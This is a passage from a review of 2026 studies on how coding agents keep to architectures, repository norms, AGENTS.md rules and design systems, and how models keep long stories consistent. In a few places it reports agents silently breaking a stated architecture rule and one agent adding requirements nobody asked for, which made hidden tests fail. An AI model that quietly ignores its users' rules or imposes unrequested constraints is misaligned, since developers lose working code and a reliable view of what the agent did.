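The agents may have broken more rules than the checkers caught. The prompt allows only services to use the repositories, but the architecture checker reports only imports that go upwards, so a route that skipped the services and fetched data straight from a repository would pass. So would a program that imported SQLAlchemy and then sent the database raw SQL. Removing the penalty also can't reveal violations in a service that never started, because that service scored zero with or without the penalty. The agents kept to the outline of the architecture, but the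 study provides little evidence about whether they followed the details.

Sometimes a rule makes a function hard to provide. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models build a task manager in which no service may call another directly. When someone comments on a task, the program has to notify the person assigned to it, but the comment service doesn't have that person's identity and isn't allowed to get it from the task service. In the best solutions, the router that receives the request passed the missing information along. Some agents given the specification in plain prose silently broke the rule.

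Canedo mainly tested whether the format of a specification matters, by writing the same architecture in five ways, from prose to code-like contracts. An AI judge's average scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed by only 0.17 points out of 10 between formats, while those for weaker models differed by up to 2.42. Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented a third of the endpoints from prose and all of them from contracts. Each combination had only three runs, so small differences mean little. The judge's scores for obeying the rules also correlated only weakly (0.21) with the results of automatic checks, which suggests that each method misses violations that the other finds.

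### Conventions that nobody stated

An agent that joins an existing project often has to work out the rules from the code. Dente and colleagues made 20 such tasks from five working versions of Conduit, all with a layered architecture, PostgreSQL and an object-relational mapper. For each task, they removed one or more features and asked the agent to restore them, giving it the API contract but no description of the architecture. In one task, the removed comment feature had taken up 245 lines in ten files.

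GPT-5.2 in OpenHands did best, passing every test in 55% of the tasks. GPT-5-mini reached 48% in OpenHands but 15% in Mini-SWE-Agent, and Qwen3-Coder-Next stayed below 17% in both. The researchers did not run their structural checkers on these tasks, so an agent could have put all the comment code in one file, unlike anything else in the project, and still have passed. These models often failed to restore a feature in someone else's code, but the scores don't measure whether they followed its conventions.

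He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, did check the conventions. They listed 160 norms for 121 tasks in six Python projects and wrote automatic checks for them. Behavioural norms concern what the code does, such as how it treats damaged text. Contribution norms concern formatting and what should accompany a change, such as tests, documentation or a changelog entry. Without extra guidance, three lightweight models met 88–96% of the behavioural norms that applied but only 25–34% of the contribution norms.

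In one task, Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to the template library Jinja. The change passed all 171 functional checks, and the agent wrote tests and updated the documentation in the code. But it left out the changelog entry that Jinja's contribution guide requires. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best of the three models, passed the functional tests in 59.5% of tasks, but it also met every norm in only 3.3%. Most of these violations would not stop the program from working, but a maintainer would have to fix them.

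He and colleagues also built RepoNorm, a system that works out a project's norms before any agent starts. It reads the contribution guides and settings, forms guesses from the code, and searches for counterexamples. For example, several Jinja functions return an "undefined" value when they receive an empty list, so a first guess might be that all functions that turn a list into one value do this. But `sum` normally returns zero and `join` returns empty text, so the system would narrow the rule to functions that pick out an existing item, such as `first` and `max`.

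In a sample of the norms that RepoNorm accepted, 86% were correct. When given its list, the three models met 33–49% of contribution norms, about a third to almost a half more than before. Their compliance with behavioural norms hardly changed because there was little room to improve.

### Rules in a file that every session loads

Many developers now write such a list themselves, in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent's software loads at the start of each session. The census *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that the median project has 818 words of instructions for its agents, and that 74% of projects include rules about code conventions.

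The files have little effect on how often agents solve tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file, and on 300 tasks from well-known projects that had none. Files written by developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points and files generated by a model lowered it by 0.5 to 2, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The generated files increased costs by 20–23%, partly because agents ran more tests and read more of the code.

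Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect in 288 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In the near misses Khatri inspected, the agents lacked skill rather than information. The study had only 17 tasks, and Khatri estimates that it had a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

But both studies scored only whether the code worked, which is not the main purpose of a rule about conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the files did change what agents do. For example, agents used the package tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

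In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents follow individual instructions in real projects. They extracted 14,902 instructions from the files of 268 repositories and had a model write a checking script for each instruction that would leave visible evidence in the code if followed. After they discarded scripts that failed their tests and instructions that applied to no later commit, 2,053 instructions remained, or 14% of the total. On average, agents followed an instruction in 60% of the commits to which it applied.

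Agents followed 54% of the instructions every time and 37% never, so few were close to that average. Many instructions had only one or two relevant commits, which makes all-or-nothing results more likely, but the split was almost as sharp among those with at least five. In the terms of the button example, this looks more like offset than scatter, because agents that never follow a rule produce files that are consistent with each other but don't match the vision. The 40 instructions about architecture did worse than most, at 38%, though with so few the difference could be chance.

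These percentages are rough. One of the researchers read 94 of the scripts and found that only 67 correctly tested the rule. Many of the faulty ones were too strict, while others counted a commit as compliant if they found nothing relevant in it. The researchers also didn't compare against agents working without the files, so some of the rules that agents always followed may describe what they would have done anyway.

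Experiments can avoid these problems by adding a rule that no agent would follow by accident. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) told agents to put the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function they added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment. The table gives the percentage of compliant sessions.

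| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Order with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| "If you add or modify…" | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| "Never add or modify… without" | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Opus 5, the stronger of the two Claude models, was less sensitive to wording, but even when given a direct order, it missed at least one function in more than a fifth of sessions. The researchers tried only one sentence of each type, so the differences may come from those particular sentences rather than the type of wording.

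Drift would appear as a rule that agents follow at first and later neglect. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used a similar marker in 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The length of the configuration file, the position of the rule, the number of files and a contradictory instruction had no detectable effect on adherence. But the odds that an agent would add the marker fell by about 5.6% with each further function it wrote in a session. If that rate stayed constant, an agent with a 90% chance of marking its first function (odds of 9 to 1) would have about an 80% chance of marking its fifteenth (odds of $9 \times 0.944^{14} \approx 4$ to 1).

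The real decline was less regular. Much of it came within the first three or four functions, and it was detectable in only two of the three longer tasks. McMillan noticed it during the analysis and had not planned to test for it. Agents also don't write functions in random order, so the later ones may be kinds they tend to leave unmarked anyway. The decline is suggestive evidence of drift within a session, for a rule that doesn't affect whether the program works.

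A test with newer models could not confirm that rules lose their effect as work proceeds. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four agents built small services in three steps, with a file of coding rules, a neutral file or no file. With the rules file, automatic checkers raised more alarms in the third step than in the first, but the increase was within the margin of error and every alarm was false. None of the agents' final code contained a real fault of the kinds the checkers covered, even without the rules file, so there were no such faults for the rules to prevent.

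Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, did worse with the rules file. It passed 99% of the hidden tests at the final step without a file and 68% with the rules, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The file required a key identifying the request for any operation that a caller might retry, such as a payment, so that a repeat would have no further effect. It also told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex demanded the key on routes where the task had not asked for one, and hidden tests failed because they never sent it. The other three agents read the requirement more narrowly, and the file's wording allows either reading.

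## A mobile app built from many screens

Users of an app see its artifact set directly, one screen after another. They notice if the back arrow is on the left of one screen and the right of the next, even if the code is tidy. Companies try to prevent this with a design system, which programmers turn into *shared components*. A component is a piece of the interface, such as a button or a navigation bar, with its own file. A screen that needs the button *imports* it from that file instead of containing a separate copy. If the company changes its shade of blue, a programmer edits the file once and the change appears on every screen that imports it.

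An agent can also write the navigation bar from scratch on each screen. A ten-screen app then has ten bars, which may differ slightly even when first written, and changing their colour takes ten edits. *Looks Right, Works Right* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents handle this when they build whole apps. Its benchmark, MobileForge, came out in July 2026.

### Rebuilding 29 apps from screenshots

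Wu and colleagues captured 309 screens from 29 consumer apps, including Airbnb, WhatsApp and Notion, with 5 to 21 screens per app. The agent received all the screenshots of one app and a description of how the screens connect, such as which icon opens the search page, and had to write a working app that reproduced the screens. It did not receive the company's design system, so it had to infer the palette and the recurring parts from the screenshots.

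Six models each built every app once, for a total of 174 runs. All used the same agent program, under a plan that put shared components before pages. When an agent signaled that it had finished, the program compiled the project and returned any errors for the agent to fix.

The researchers scored each project on five axes: whether it built, whether its navigation worked, how closely it matched the screenshots, how easy the code would be to maintain, and how much time and money the run used. All 174 projects built, which Wu and colleagues credit to the program that returned the errors. They say a benchmark would have to remove this help for compilation to separate strong models from weak ones.

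Navigation was less reliable. Each link constrains two screens at once. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 92% of the 701 navigation tests, while GPT-5 Mini passed 58%. Each test opens its starting screen directly, so one broken link can't make later tests fail, as a broken login could in the Conduit tests. The researchers labelled a sample of 64 failures by hand, and about half involved a control that was in the right place but did nothing when clicked. The compiler doesn't catch this because the code is valid.

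The tests mostly judge success by whether the web address changes to the expected one. *VISTA* (2026), another benchmark of app building, found that this method can wrongly pass a page that shows only a fallback, or wrongly fail one whose content changes while the address stays the same.

### Measuring what the screens share

Wu and colleagues computed three statistics from the code that bear on coherence:

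- *Component reuse* is the average number of times that a project imports each of its shared components.
- *Unused components* are the percentage of shared components that no file imports.
- *Colour consistency* is the proportion of colour settings that come from a small recurring palette instead of one-off shades.

An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the appearance of the rebuilt screens from 1 to 5 on layout (30% of the total), style (25%), content (25%) and consistency across screens (20%). For each navigation test, it also ranked the six models' results from most to least faithful to the original.

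To check the judge, the researchers hid the original screenshot among the candidates to be ranked. The original is identical to the reference, so a judge that compares the pictures should put it first. If the judge put anything else first, they discarded the ranking and ran it again. In trials on 33 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always passed. GPT-5.1 passed only about 35% of the time. It recognised the reference but often put it last, on the grounds that it "is not an independent candidate".

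The hidden reference therefore tests both whether a judge can see the images and whether it follows the ranking instruction. The test is easy because spotting an identical picture is much simpler than ranking two flawed copies. On that harder task, the judge chose the same best version as a human in 84% of 55 cases. Neither check covered the 1-to-5 scores, which include the rating for consistency.

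| Model | Visual score (1–5) | Component reuse | Unused components | Colour consistency | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.99 | 3.83 | 19.9% | 0.81 | 1,441 |
| GPT-5 | 2.64 | 4.23 | 7.8% | 0.80 | 668 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.56 | 2.98 | 21.4% | 0.80 | 920 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.37 | 3.04 | 12.9% | 0.85 | 1,290 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.00 | 2.84 | 17.6% | 0.78 | 1,176 |
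| GPT-5 Mini | 1.60 | 3.49 | 12.8% | 0.74 | 436 |

The reuse figure can be misleading because it is an average over however many shared components an app has. If a ten-screen app has a separate navigation bar on every screen and shares only one icon, which all ten screens import, its reuse is 10. Another ten-screen app might share its navigation bar across all its screens and have five smaller components that each appear on two. Its reuse is only 20 ÷ 6, or 3.3, although it shares far more. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest reuse in the table but the most shared components, 9.2 per app against 4.0 for Opus. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 26 imports per app for Flash and 15 for Opus.

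### Is consistency the bottleneck?

Wu and colleagues conclude that keeping pages consistent, rather than drawing single screens, is "the dominant remaining bottleneck". They attribute this to the models often rewriting the navigation bar on each page, so that its colours and sizes varied. This is plausible, since in *ComUICoder* (2026), a study of website generation, methods that did not produce component-based code naturally had a reuse rate of zero. But the MobileForge agents' plan included a step for shared components, so if they still rewrote the bar, a general instruction to share components was not enough.

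The published scores don't support the claim that consistency accounts for most of the gap. Wu and colleagues report only the combined visual score, even in their appendix, but the weights limit how much consistency can have contributed. Writing $L$, $S$, $C$ and $K$ for the scores on layout, style, content and consistency, the points lost are:

$$5 - \text{score} = 0.30(5-L) + 0.25(5-S) + 0.25(5-C) + 0.20(5-K)$$

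Consistency has a weight of 0.20 and can drop by at most 4 points, because no score can be below 1. It can therefore account for at most $0.20 \times 4 = 0.8$ of the 2.01 points Opus lost, or 40%. For GPT-5 Mini, which lost 3.40 points, the limit is 24%. Even if all four scores had equal weight, consistency could explain at most about half of Opus's loss. Consistency may still have been the weakest of the four scores, but at least half of the lost points came from the other three.

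The combined scores are uncertain. Every model built every app, so averaging the scores by model or by app should give the same result. But the published model scores average 2.36, while the app scores average 2.85. The navigation results agree when averaged both ways, so the visual scores were probably calculated differently for models than for apps.

Wu and colleagues also suggest that having many screens makes the problem worse. If so, larger apps should have lower visual scores, but across the 29 apps the correlation between the number of pages the agents built and the visual score is only −0.13. WhatsApp, with 15.5 pages on average, had the third-highest score, and Apple News, with 9, had the lowest. There could still be a modest effect of size, since consistency is only a fifth of the score and apps differ in many other ways. They call the variation between navigation bars "drift",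 but they did not test whether later screens were further off than earlier ones, so it may be scatter with no trend.

Colour consistency of 0.74 to 0.85 is compatible with their explanation. If the palette contains two blues, one screen can use the lighter blue for its navigation bar and the next screen the darker one, and both count as consistent. The measure also ignores size and spacing. A better test would compare the navigation bars with each other. *WebCoderBench* (2026) does this for the cards and icons on a website, checking, for instance, whether icons have the same size and line weight.

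*FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of newer models, points the other way. It gave eleven models 84 product briefs covering 783 screens in total, along with the colours, typefaces and basic components to use. The models had to design the screens in Figma, a program professional designers use. Three AI judges scored the results on six qualities, and consistency scored highest for ten of the eleven models, at 80–93%. Layout scores varied much more, from 55% to 88%. Newer models may have improved, the supplied design system may have made consistency easier, or the difference may come from the task, since these models created new designs instead of copying existing ones.

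FigmaEval's consistency score is also lenient. It comes from two questions worth two points each, and a set with a few mismatched screens can still get half marks. Both questions are about whether the screens match each other, so a set like A in the button example, where every radius is wrong in the same way, could get full marks. In 68% of runs, the data or logic contained contradictions, such as a progress bar that did not match the number beside it. As in the design sets of Ren and colleagues, a uniform look did not guarantee consistent facts.

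All of these consistency ratings depend on AI judges that are better at overall impressions than at finding a particular fault. *AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models two versions of a web page, one with deliberate visual faults, and asked them to identify the faulty version, the kinds of fault it had, and where they were. The best model got all three right in 24.7% of cases. A judge may therefore notice that a set of screens looks uneven without being able to identify the navigation bar that differs.

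### Good looks and shared parts

The best-looking apps in MobileForge did not have the best-organised code. Opus 4.6 ranked first in appearance for 26 of the 29 apps, but it wrote more than twice as much code as GPT-5, in files two and a half times as long. GPT-5 had the highest component reuse and the smallest percentage of unused components, and it cost $0.50 per app, compared with $2.90 for Opus. Wu and colleagues would choose Opus for a team that wants its app to match the design closely and GPT-5 for a team that has to maintain the code.

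The contrast is smaller than it looks in percentages. Opus wrote only about four shared components per app, so the 19.9% it left unused is less than one component, compared with about 0.4 for GPT-5. Short code can also mean that something is missing. GPT-5 Mini wrote the least code and had the worst visual score, and in six of its nine sampled navigation failures the needed control was absent or covered. The results also don't establish Wu and colleagues' conclusion that maintainability and appearance are unrelated. Ranking the six models by reuse and by visual score gives a correlation of 0.54, though six models are too few to show whether the two are related.

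*TaoD2C-Bench* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that generated code can look right without having the right structure. It tested how well eight models used an existing component library when turning 421 designs into code. The designs came from commercial platforms, mostly for online shopping. Experts had recorded which library component each part of a design required and how to set it, for example that a switch should be on. The researchers scored the match with F1, a measure that reaches 100 only if a model includes everything required and nothing wrong. The average was 57 for choosing the right component and 37 for its settings.

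GPT-5.6 Terra's pages, for example, scored 86 for visual similarity but only 62 for components and 44 for settings. When the researchers supplied the experts' requirements, the scores for components and settings rose to 82 and 66, while visual similarity rose by less than a point. Someone who checked only the screenshots would have missed almost all of the improvement. Even when told which components the design system required, the model failed to use some of them correctly.

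MobileForge is also limited by having each model build each app only once, since repeated runs can differ. In *ShopGym* (2026), for example, a system generated a furniture shop three times from one specification, and AI judges rated the visual similarity of the results between 0.785 and 0.875 out of 1. Averaging over 29 apps reduces the effect of luck, but the small gap in reuse between Opus and GPT-5 could still change in another round. The agents also wrote web pages sized for a phone instead of native phone apps. The six models were the ones available in April 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how consistent an app by Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would be.

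### Fixing the style before the pages

If agents produce inconsistent screens because they decide the same thing many times, one remedy is to decide it once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *INFINITEWEB*, do this in a system that generates websites on which other agents can practise. It starts from a short description, such as "online bookstore website", and a picture of a site whose style it should follow, and then works in this order:

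1. The system lists tasks that a visitor might want to do, such as finding a book and buying it.
2. From these tasks, it derives the pages the site needs, the data they share and the functions they may call. Every page that adds a book to the basket then calls the same function with the same information.
3. A model extracts a style specification from the picture, covering colours, fonts, spacing and the look of components such as buttons.
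4. The system generates one page frame, with a shared header and footer and a list of named style values that every page looks up.
5. Only then does it generate the individual pages.

This gives the app a single navigation bar, so the screens can't end up with ten different ones. It also keeps screens from inheriting each other's errors. If an agent copies each screen from the one before, small departures can accumulate, as in set C of the button example. Screens that all follow the same specification can still differ in whatever it leaves open, such as the arrangement of a product card, and an error in the specification, such as a wrong colour, will appear on every screen.

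On WebGen-Bench, a test of generated websites, InfiniteWeb passed 82.8% of the design checks, compared with 76.4% for Codex and 61.1% for Claude Code, all using GPT-5. It isn't clear how much of this lead came from setting the style first. Zhang and colleagues tried their system without its cycle of testing and repair, and with a weaker model, but the main experiments did not include a version without the shared frame. Their separate comparison of visual quality used one screenshot per website, so it couldn't measure whether the pages matched each other.

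A detailed style description in the prompt may be enough for simple cases. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) replaced a short section on style with one that specified colours and fonts, and pages on unrelated topics took on the same look, including their generated pictures and icons. The researchers show this in screenshots but did not measure it. *Design Anything*, a system by Ren and colleagues, goes further. It keeps decisions in a written contract outside the model and feeds a chosen design into later steps, so the agent doesn't have to describe it again. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 90% of its tested image pairs showed the same object, against 75% for Codex. It had no such lead in shared visual rules, which set the general look.

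Agents do not always consult the design system they are given. FigmaEval instructed every model to read the visual guidelines and reuse the components. Claude Opus 5.5 inspected the design system before making changes in all of its runs, but GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in only 14–29% of theirs. These three models still scored 86–87% for consistency, so their screens largely matched each other even when the models had apparently not looked closely at the design system.

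### When a shared look is only a default

Screens can match because a model tends to design everything in the same way. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in October 2026 by giving 15 models 160 briefs in 80 pairs. The two briefs in a pair had the same goal and type of page but different kinds of business, brands and content. For example, a model might design dashboards for two companies in unrelated trades. Models could not see their earlier designs, so any resemblance could not come from copying.

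The researchers scored how distinct two designs were on a scale from 0 to 1. Their program divides each page into sections, matches similar sections across the two pages, and gives more weight to larger and more visible sections. Arrangement counts for 90% of the score and colour for 10%. To check the scores, the researchers showed three people two pairs of designs at a time and asked them to choose the pair whose designs were more alike. The scores matched their choice in 82.5% of the 80 cases with a clear choice.

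| Comparison | Models | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Same brief, designs from different models (or from a person and a model) | 0.592 | 0.764 |
| Paired briefs for different businesses, same model (or two human designs) | 0.581 | 0.902 |

Changing the business and its content changed the models' designs much less than it changed the human designers' work. GPT-6 Astra had the most distinctive style of any model given the same brief (0.646), but its designs also varied least between businesses (0.472). It seems to have a recognisable house style that it applies to different clients. All the models satisfied more than 90% of the stated requirements, so the similarity didn't come from ignoring the briefs. GPT-6 Astra satisfied 99.1%, slightly more than the human designers' 98.0%.

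An agent's default style could raise its consistency score even if the agent ignores the client's vision. Suppose a bank asks for ten screens and the agent gives them all its usual cards and sidebar. A judge who compares the screens with each other will find them coherent, though the agent might have given a hospital the same screens with a different logo. An evaluator can check for this by giving the agent another client's brief and seeing how much the screens change. If the bank's design system specifies a layout, comparing each screen with that system is more direct.

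The briefs left the visual style open and did not ask for variety, so falling back on a default was reasonable, and the figures don't show that models would override a style they had been given. Several designers produced the human reference, using public galleries for inspiration, so part of the 0.902 may reflect differences between people rather than variation within one designer's work. All four authors work for Kombai, which develops AI products for interface design and has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models produce repetitive work.

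## Long stories that contradict themselves

App screens mostly have to look alike, but the chapters of a story have to agree on facts. If a character has blue eyes in chapter 2, they should not be green in chapter 30. Usually nobody specified the eye color, so the model made it up, and everything it writes afterwards has to match.

A story is a single artifact, but its chapters are much like the documents in an artifact set. Each can read well alone, and later ones depend on details that earlier ones settled. The main difference is that a story records those details in one text, whereas a program's requirements and design documents may each record them separately.

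*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models keep to facts they have made up. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, released in March 2026, has 2,000 prompts based on stories from seven public collections. Each prompt calls for 8,000 to 10,000 words. For example, one is for a story about a pizza-shop manager in rural Alaska who makes a late delivery and runs into a moose. In 751 prompts, the model gets only a minimal plot. In the rest, it continues an opening, expands an outline, or fills in the middle between a given beginning and end.

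The researchers sort contradictions into five categories with 19 subtypes:

| Category | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and details | Appearance, names, quantities | A man's blue eyes become emerald |
| Time and plot | Dates, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, broken causal logic, abandoned plot elements | Heavy snow falls on a scorching July day |
| Character | Memory, knowledge, changes of skill, forgotten abilities | A man claims never to have met a woman he knows |
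| World rules | Core rules, social norms, geography | One spell exhausts a witch, who later casts three with ease |
| Style | Perspective, tone, writing style | The narration slips from "I" to "he" |

All five compare the story only with itself, so they would find no errors in a consistent story about a submarine, even if the prompt was for a story about a moose.

### How the checker finds a contradiction

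An AI judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, checks each story in four steps:

1. It reads the story with separate instructions for each category and extracts passages that might conflict, such as descriptions of a character named Dorian.
2. It compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. Dorian's eyes are blue in paragraph 6, but in paragraph 17 he and his twin have matching emerald eyes, so this pair is contradictory.
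3. For each contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions, the type of error and the reason they conflict.
4. It puts these records into a report with a fixed format.

A person can check the judge's work against the quotations, and some of the published examples don't hold up. In one, a hitchhiker has been on the road since "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later gives the time as "about six years". The judge read this as a contradiction between ten years and six, but both statements are true if the conversation happens in 1996. In another, the narrator lives under a ruined opera house and describes a night when it was full of life, which could be a memory.

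To test the checker, the researchers had a model plant 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The checker found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports matched a planted error. Two professional web novelists found an average of 14% each, and 66% of their reports matched. (The text of the study gives 17% for the writers, but its table gives 14%.)

This shows that the checker finds more planted errors than two writers reading in a hurry, who received a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days. The result doesn't show how well the checker agrees with people about ordinary stories, because nobody asked the writers to review its reports on those. The checker also missed nearly half of the planted errors, including 65% of the style errors.

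A stronger judge can find more contradictions, but false alarms remain a problem. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and modified its instructions. It flagged all 120 blatant contradictions they planted. They also planted 24 pairs of consistent statements, and the judge flagged an error in 79% of them, mostly because the inserted text looked like a change of style.

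### Errors per 10,000 words

A longer story has more chances to go wrong, so Li, Guo and colleagues divide the number of errors by the length. They call the result *consistency error density*:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{words} / 10{,}000}$$

A 9,000-word story with three errors has a density of 3 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.3 errors per 10,000 words. A model's score is the average density of its stories, so errors in short stories count heavily. One error in an 800-word story gives a density of 12.5.

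Wan and Chen point out that the benchmark's published code counts subtypes with at least one contradiction, not individual contradictions. If all three errors in the example were about eye colour, the code would count one, and the density would be 1.1.

| Model or system | Density | Facts | Time and plot | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 0.061 | 0.024 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
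| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 0.132 | 0.108 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.224 | 0.128 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 0.184 | 0.102 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.163 | 0.440 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| DOME (multi-step writing system) | 1.033 | 0.591 | 0.288 | 8,399 | 0.84 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1.079 | 1.050 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-4o wrote about a seventh as much, far less than the prompts asked for. So the researchers also ranked the models on each prompt by words ÷ (1 + errors), which rewards length. Among these models, all of which are now old, GPT-5 had an average rank of 3.05 and GPT-4o had an average rank of 17.59.

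ConStory-Bench has no stories by people, so it can't show whether a human novelist would do better. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) compared human and AI stories, using still older models. The models rewrote classic short stories in a modern setting, and an AI judge found plot holes in the rewrites more than twice as often as in the originals.

### What the patterns say about causes

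Errors of fact and time were the most common in most models. The checker is better at finding these than errors of style, but not by enough to explain the gap. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, dividing each error density by the share of planted errors that the checker caught gives about 0.36 for facts, 0.21 for time and 0.01 for style. Wan and Chen also found that these two categories were the most common, using newer models and a different judge.

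Li, Guo and colleagues also say that contradictions cluster around the middle, 40–60% of the way through a story, but their averages only weakly support this. Of the seven subtypes with reported positions, only two have an average in that range, and four of the others average between 34% and 40%. Even an average near the middle wouldn't show clustering, since errors spread evenly through a story would also average 50%.

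A better baseline is random placement, which would put the original fact about 33% of the way through a story on average and the contradiction about 67%. In the six subtypes other than changes of perspective, the fact came at 20–24% and the contradiction at 34–49%. Contradictions therefore came earlier than they would by chance, whereas drift should make them cluster towards the end. A judge that overlooks errors in the last chapters could produce the same pattern.

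The number of errors rose roughly in a straight line with the length of the story, so the error rate was roughly steady. The researchers describe this as errors accumulating, but with drift, errors would become more frequent as the story went on and the line would curve upwards.

The finding about *entropy* concerns how unsure a model is of its next word. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Entropy measures how widely it spreads those probabilities:

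$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If a model gives "blue" a 100% chance of following "Her eyes were", its entropy at that point is 0 bits. The entropy is 1 bit if "blue" and "green" are the only options and equally likely, and 2 bits if there are four equally likely colours. In two Qwen models, average entropy was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the stories as a whole. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that a model "does not err unknowingly" and suggest that a rise in entropy could trigger a check.

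High entropy may not cause the errors. Contradictions tend to involve names, dates and colours, and a model has many plausible options for those even when it gets them right. Whole stories are full of predictable words, so error passages would have higher entropy than whole stories even if entropy had no effect on errors. A fairer comparison would use later mentions of the same kinds of detail that the model recalled correctly. The study also doesn't report how many correct passages an entropy alarm would flag, which determines whether the alarm is useful.

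Errors of different kinds tended to occur in the same stories. Factual errors had a correlation of 0.30 with character errors, 0.26 with errors about world rules and 0.18 with errors about time. Style errors were almost uncorrelated with the rest. The researchers suspect a shared mechanism, such as losing track of who is who. But their figures pool all the models, and a weak model makes more errors of every kind. The judge may also count one mistake several times. In Wan and Chen's test, it filed each planted contradiction under an average of about four subtypes, which would produce a correlation without any shared cause in the writing.

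### Keeping a record of the story

If models contradict themselves because they lose track of what they wrote, an explicit record should help. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes scene by scene and keeps such a record. The fixed part of the record holds the premise, the rules of the world, the characters' permanent traits and the style. The part that changes with each scene holds events, each character's current situation, relationships, the timeline and unresolved plot threads.

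Suppose that in the next scene Nora has to give Sam the key to a lighthouse. Before writing it, ConWriter sets three kinds of condition:

- **What must already be true:** Nora has the key, and both of them are at the harbour.
- **What must be true afterwards:** Sam has the key.
- **What must not happen:** Sam learns what the key opens, because the plot saves that for later.

The model then drafts the scene, and ConWriter checks the draft against these conditions and the record. If Nora posts the key from another town, the system has the model rewrite the conflicting sentences and checks again, up to a set number of times. Only a scene that passes can update the record, so that later scenes don't build on a mistake. ConWriter also estimates how uncertain the model was about each sentence, using token probabilities where available, and checks uncertain scenes more thoroughly.

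Li, Yang and colleagues compared ConWriter with writing the story directly and with DOME, which stores facts in a graph. They used 20 ConStory-Bench prompts, three models and three minimum story lengths. The table gives the average error density, with o4-mini as the judge.

| Minimum length | Direct | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 words | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
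| 12,000 words | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

For individual models, ConWriter cut error density by 51–87%, except in one case where direct writing already had no errors. But some of these percentages are based on very few errors. With Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, the published figures imply that each method had one detected error in 20 stories. ConWriter's density was 79% lower only because its error was in a story of about 14,000 words.

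The gain is more convincing in other tests. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 3,000 words, the figures imply that errors fell from nine or ten to one. At 12,000 words, they imply about 26 errors in 60 directly written stories and about 14 in ConWriter's, which were a quarter longer on average.

The effect of each part of ConWriter is harder to determine. In one setting, removing the changing record raised the density from 0.13 to 0.75, removing the checks raised it to 0.68, and removing the uncertainty estimates raised it to 0.55. But all three reduced versions also produced about twice as much text as the full system, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the removed part.

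ConWriter used 3 to 13 times as many tokens as direct writing on the prompts where the researchers measured token use. It also did not reliably finish with GPT-5 at the two longer lengths. After repeated corrections, GPT-5 either left the errors in place or fixed them and missed the required length.

### Do longer stories have more errors per page?

With direct writing, some models had a lower error density at 12,000 words than at 3,000. Grok 4 Fast, for example, went from 1.39 errors per 10,000 words to 0.41. Li, Yang and colleagues explain that length raises the risk of errors, but that density divides the number of errors by length. If a 3,000-word story with one error grows to 12,000 words and gains a second, its density falls from 3.3 to 1.7. They add that models differ in their habits and that their sample was small. At 3,000 words, a single error moves the average of 20 stories by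 about 0.17.

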